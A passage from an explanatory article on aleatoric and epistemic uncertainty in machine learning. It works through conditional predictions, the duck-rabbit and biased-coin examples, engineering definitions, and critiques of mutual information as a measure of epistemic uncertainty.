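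3. How did the researchers choose the inputs in each batch? Random batches of complex inputs rarely contain related labels, and batches with only one input cannot reveal false dependence between different inputs.
4. Does the joint prediction beat the same model's marginals multiplied together? If not, the disagreement it reports is not improving its predictions.
5. Do total error and regret rank the test inputs differently? If they don't, a measure of total uncertainty would do just as well.
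6. Did the researchers check the size of the epistemic uncertainty as well as its order? Deciding whether another label is worth its price requires the size.
7. Did the method start with assumptions taken from the process that generated the test data? Its advantage may be smaller on real problems.
8. Does the test match the intended use? Success at detecting unfamiliar images is weak evidence that a method will choose useful labels.

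## What the uncertainty could be reduced by

The conditional prediction for the duck-rabbit forecasts only the effect of seeing another randomly chosen person's label for the same drawing. Someone who wants a better prediction could also collect labels for other drawings, improve the model, or learn more about the person who will answer. How much each would help depends on why the model predicts 0.5.

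| Further information | People are known to be evenly split | Everyone says "rabbit", but the network has not learned this |
|---|---|---|
| More labels for this drawing | No help | One label can settle it |
| Labels for other drawings | No help | Help if they teach the network what rabbits look like |
| A better model | No help | Helps if the existing data already contain the answer |
| Facts about the person labelling | Can help a lot | No help, because everyone answers alike |

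To illustrate the last row, suppose half of all labellers keep pet rabbits, and 90% of those who do say "rabbit", against 10% of everyone else. The label rate for the drawing is then 0.5, so someone who knows only the drawing has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next answer. Someone who also knows whether the labeller keeps rabbits predicts 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits. If people never change their minds, knowing what the same person said yesterday leaves no uncertainty. So once the label rate is known, more labels can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, but other information may.

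The usual joint prediction does not show this. Two people chosen at random still answer independently, so each pair of answers has a probability of 0.25 and the conditional prediction stays at 0.5. The dependence appears only if both people come from the same group. The conditional prediction is then 0.82, as it was for two tosses of a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. A researcher who suspects that some characteristic of labellers is related to their answers can therefore test this by pairing people who share it.

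Recording a new fact also gives the model something new to learn. Suppose a network has seen 98 evenly split labels for the drawing, none of which records whether the labeller keeps rabbits, and must now predict a rabbit keeper's answer. If it treats the overall split as exactly even and assigns equal probability to every label rate among rabbit keepers, it still predicts 0.5. But its epistemic uncertainty has risen from 0.007 to 0.28 bits, and one rabbit keeper's label would move the prediction to 0.67, whereas one more label would have moved the original prediction only to 0.505. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same effect when a classifier receives a second feature. The classes separate better, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but the data cover less of the larger feature space, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

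### Two joint predictions that look alike

A table in which two labels always match means different things depending on whether it comes from a Bayesian model or a model trained on pairs. A Bayesian model's joint prediction reflects the uncertainty that remains given its training data, while a calibrated pair model's joint prediction reflects how much the true label rates vary among inputs the model cannot distinguish.

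An extreme version of Johnson and colleagues' example of two oppositely biased coins shows how these meanings differ. A device photographs a coin and predicts how it will land. Half of the coins always land heads and half always land tails, but the two kinds look identical in the photographs. The device has trained on one flip of each of a great many coins, so it predicts heads with probability 0.5.

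If someone flips each coin twice and trains the device on the pairs, it will learn that the two flips always match. Its table will then be the same as the one for a rabbit that the network has not learned, even though the device can learn nothing more from the kind of data it started with.

| What the device gets | Uncertainty about this coin's next flip |
|---|---|
| A million single flips of other coins | 1 bit |
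| A larger network, but the same camera | 1 bit |
| One flip of this coin | 0 bits |
| A camera that shows a mark distinguishing the coins, and a few flips to learn what it means | 0 bits |

Unlike the pair model, which treats two flips as fully dependent, a Bayesian model that assumes the photograph determines the probability of heads ends up treating them as independent. If it starts from a uniform belief about that probability, its probability of a second heads after a first falls from 0.67 towards 0.5 as it trains on more flips, split evenly between heads and tails.

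The Bayesian model correctly predicts that flips of two different coins with the same photograph match half the time, and the pair model correctly predicts that two flips of the same coin always match. The Bayesian model fails only when someone uses it for two flips of the same coin, because it assumes that any bias would show in the photograph.

A more careful Bayesian model could allow for hidden biases. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses: either every coin is fair, or half always land heads and half always land tails. The probability of two heads from one coin is then (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.375, so the probability of a second head after a first is 0.375 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75. It will still be 0.75 after a million single flips of different coins, because both hypotheses give each of those flips a 0.5 chance of heads. Flipping a few coins twice would soon show which hypothesis is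 right, as a second doctor's opinion does for the X-rays.

The pair table gives the device's pair covariance as 0.25, which is how much its expected squared error would fall if it predicted each coin's true bias. A better camera or network could reduce the error by at most this much by telling the coins apart. Ahdritz and colleagues accordingly treat epistemic uncertainty as a property of the predictor, whereas an input's aleatoric uncertainty exists even without a predictor.

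But the table doesn't show how to get the gain. The camera may be too coarse to show a distinguishing mark, the network may be too small to use a visible mark, or it may have been trained on too few coins to learn that the mark matters. All three produce the same table, and more single flips help only in the last case. A simple check is to train the device on half of the data and then on all of it. If its log loss on single flips of new coins is the same both times, doubling the data again will probably not help.

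### A property of the model or of the world

Engineers had noticed much earlier that the classification depends on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if not. By this definition, half of the uncertainty about the duck-rabbit changed from aleatory to epistemic when somebody thought of asking about pets.

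They still consider the distinction useful, partly because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other. For example, suppose two bolts each fail with probability 0.1. If that is the known failure rate, both fail with probability 0.01. If instead there is a 10% chance that the whole batch is bad and every bolt in it fails, both fail with probability 0.1. An engineer who mistook the second case for the first would underestimate the risk of both failing tenfold, because they would have multiplied the marginals, as in the duck-rabbit example.

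The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a US panel on earthquake hazard, gives an example in which the choice of model changes how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. One model treats earthquakes in a region as random events with a constant rate. Another describes individual faults, whose number, location and state of stress are largely unknown. Both give about the same average hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty. The panel concludes that classifying uncertainty as epistemic or aleatory is ambiguous unless one regards all of it as epistemic.

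It also questions whether the distinction should always affect decisions. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but a rational person would accept the same bets in both cases. A decision can, however, depend on how far an estimate may later move. If the estimated hazard for a building rises above a legal limit, the owner must pay for expensive strengthening, whereas a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain. The owner should therefore consider possible changes in the estimate before building. Conditional predictions describe these changes, and one can calculate them without first deciding which uncertainty is epistemic.

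The argument from better models, taken far enough, implies that no uncertainty is aleatoric. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that even a die roll becomes deterministic if one measures all the relevant physical quantities. *It's all in your head* (2026) takes the related view, which it traces to de Finetti, that every probability is a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance.

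Engineers who keep the distinction reply that it separates two tasks. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* uses the example of wind load on a building. More records improve the estimate of how often strong gusts occur, but they don't determine when the next one will come. This reply is convincing when the inputs are fixed, but less so when a system can choose them. As the ICLR blog post points out, a chatbot that is unsure what a user means can ask. Its uncertainty can correctly be called irreducible given the conversation so far and reducible given what it could do next.

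### Several quantities under two names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes a different criticism, which applies even if everyone agrees on the model. It argues that machine-learning researchers use two terms for more than two quantities. Suppose a network starts with a uniform belief about the duck-rabbit, trains on labels from October, when people are evenly split, and then has to predict labels at Easter, when 90% say "rabbit". At least four numbers could claim to be its aleatoric uncertainty:

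| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the labels it trains on | 1 |
| Entropy of the labels it has to predict | 0.47 |
| Entropy of its prediction after unlimited October labels | 1 |
| Its present estimate, averaged over its belief | 0.72 |

The first and third numbers agree only because this network can represent the October label rate. A network that has to give the same prediction for several drawings might converge to a different value. Epistemic uncertainty is just as unclear. Mutual information, the standard measure, is 0.28 bits before training, but the prediction starts and ends at 0.5, so even unlimited October labels will not reduce its entropy.

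The paper proposes replacing the two terms with reducible and irreducible uncertainty, defined by three choices:

1. A loss, which determines how to measure uncertainty.
2. A learning method, which determines how predictions change with data.
3. A policy for collecting data, which determines what the data will be.

Reducible uncertainty is then the present uncertainty minus what would remain, on average, after collecting unlimited data under the policy. For the coin device, it is 0 bits if the policy is to flip new coins once each, and 1 bit if it is to flip the same coin again. Changing the camera requires a new calculation because it changes the inputs to the learning method. The policy stops mattering only under strict conditions, such as a correct Bayesian model that updates exactly and receives data from across the input space.

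Nobody can collect unlimited data, so the paper recommends focusing less on the full division of uncertainty and more on how much a specified, finite amount of data is expected to help. Conditional predictions are the smallest case, with one additional label.

### Do entropy and mutual information measure the two parts?

The usual measures divide the entropy of a prediction into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but argue that the parts should not be called aleatoric and epistemic. They start from the premise that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest for a uniform belief, which they take to represent complete ignorance, and should not change if a belief moves along the scale without becoming wider or narrower.

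Mutual information has neither property. For a uniform belief it is 0.28 bits, less than the aleatoric part of 0.72 bits, even though the model has seen no data. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit for the belief that the label rate is either 0 or 1, which already excludes every value in between. It is also lower for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 than for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, although both are equally wide. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, a smaller difference than the 0.04 and 0.08 that Wimmer and colleagues print, but in the same direction.

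They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. The ICLR blog post describes an open dispute over how much epistemic uncertainty there is in the belief that a probability is either 0 or 1. The uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the plausible models, and close to zero if it means how many models are still plausible.

One label is enough to learn the label rate under the either-0-or-1 belief. It has a much smaller effect under a uniform belief, where reducing the standard deviation of the label rate to 0.05 takes about a hundred labels if people are evenly split. Mutual information is therefore higher for the drawing with the either-0-or-1 belief, and someone with money for one label should choose that drawing. Estimating how many labels the whole job will take requires a measure that treats the uniform belief as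 further from completion.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to get the total. A fully ignorant model should have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must be zero, even for a drawing that divides people evenly. They argue that total minus epistemic uncertainty can at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy division avoids the contradiction by giving the ignorant model an aleatoric part of 0.72 bits, but this is an average over the model's belief, and the true value may be as low as 0 bits or as high as 1.

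This affects real estimates. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the training data for image classifiers from 1% to 100% of the available data, the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four tests, although the images and their labels were no less ambiguous. The ICLR blog post cites similar evidence from Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Inputs therefore fall in almost the same order under both estimates, and reporting both adds little.

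*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes the entanglement to estimation error from limited data, which would mean the underlying quantities are still distinct. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) tries to reduce the entanglement by training one part of the network to predict the model's errors and a separate part on disagreement among labellers. Across five datasets, this made the two estimates much less correlated without reducing predictive performance. Adding random noise to one estimate would also lower the correlation, so the stronger evidence of separation is that the aleatoric estimate tracked how ambiguous people found the inputs, while the epistemic one responded more to prediction errors and the amount of data.

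### When the measure contradicts the definition

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, June 2026) proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is incompatible with its standard definition, as uncertainty that more training data would remove. The proof needs only two inputs, which can be pictured as drawings. Suppose a network trains only on labels for the duck-rabbit, which half of people call a duck and half a rabbit. It must then predict the label of a new drawing that everyone reads the same way, and that label is equally likely to be "rabbit" or "duck".

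The duck-rabbit labels contain no information about the new drawing, so the mutual information between the new label and the unknown answer stays at 1 bit however many of them the network is trained on. All of the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it meets the definition, because more training data never reduces it. It isn't aleatoric either, since a single label for the new drawing would remove it.

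Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that would disappear with more data from the same source, and uncertainty that would disappear only with data from a different source. Young argues that broadening "reducible" to mean reducible by some data or other gives up the original definition and makes reducibility depend on which data one may collect, which is the point of the theorem. The broader definition also wouldn't help a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.

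In a less extreme, more practical version of the example, one training label in a thousand belongs to the new drawing. The chance that the training data includes no label for it is then about 90% after 100 labels, 37% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000. The expected uncertainty is therefore still 0.90 bits after 100 labels, whereas requesting one label for the new drawing would have removed it.

New information can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two sisters label the duck-rabbit independently, each with an even chance of saying "rabbit". Learning one sister's answer tells you nothing about the other's. Then you learn that they gave the same answer. You still have 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer, but learning one would now settle the other. Young uses an example of the same form, with three bits in place of the sisters, to show that anyone who defines epistemic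 uncertainty as the uncertainty that data reduces has to allow for data that creates it.

Young also offers a test for whether more data from the current source can help. If the source contains no information about the unknown, the true epistemic uncertainty cannot fall as data accumulate, so a statistically significant fall shows that the source is informative. The test was correct in all 20 control runs. Ensemble disagreement is not a safe substitute for the true epistemic uncertainty in this test, because in one of Young's experiments the disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

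### Which claims need a definition

Three statements about conditional predictions hold under every definition above, provided one says which two labels the joint prediction is for:

- The joint prediction determines how the model's prediction for one label should change once the other is known.
- If the joint prediction is calibrated for such pairs, seeing one label lowers the expected log loss on the other by their mutual information.
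- If the labels belong to an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever and their pair covariance is zero, the model expects nothing from further labels of that kind, however many there are.

None of these uses the words "aleatoric" or "epistemic". Other common claims are incomplete until someone makes a choice.

| Claim | What one has to choose |
|---|---|
| "More data would help" | The data: labels for this drawing, labels for other drawings, or new facts about the labellers |
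| "The remaining uncertainty is irreducible" | What has to stay fixed: the inputs, the model or the source of the data |
| "A third of the uncertainty is epistemic" | The loss: for a uniform belief, the share is 33% under squared error and 28% under log loss |
| "The model is as ignorant as it can be" | Whether ignorance means that the next label would have a large effect or that many label rates are still plausible |
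| "The model knows the label rate" | The population and the time: all labellers or only rabbit keepers, October or Easter |

One can often avoid the disputed words by stating the kind of data, the amount and the loss. For a network with a uniform belief about the duck-rabbit, "28% of the uncertainty is epistemic" could become "one more randomly chosen person's label for this drawing should reduce the log loss on the next person's label by 0.08 bits on average". Anyone with pairs of labels for similar drawings can check the second statement.
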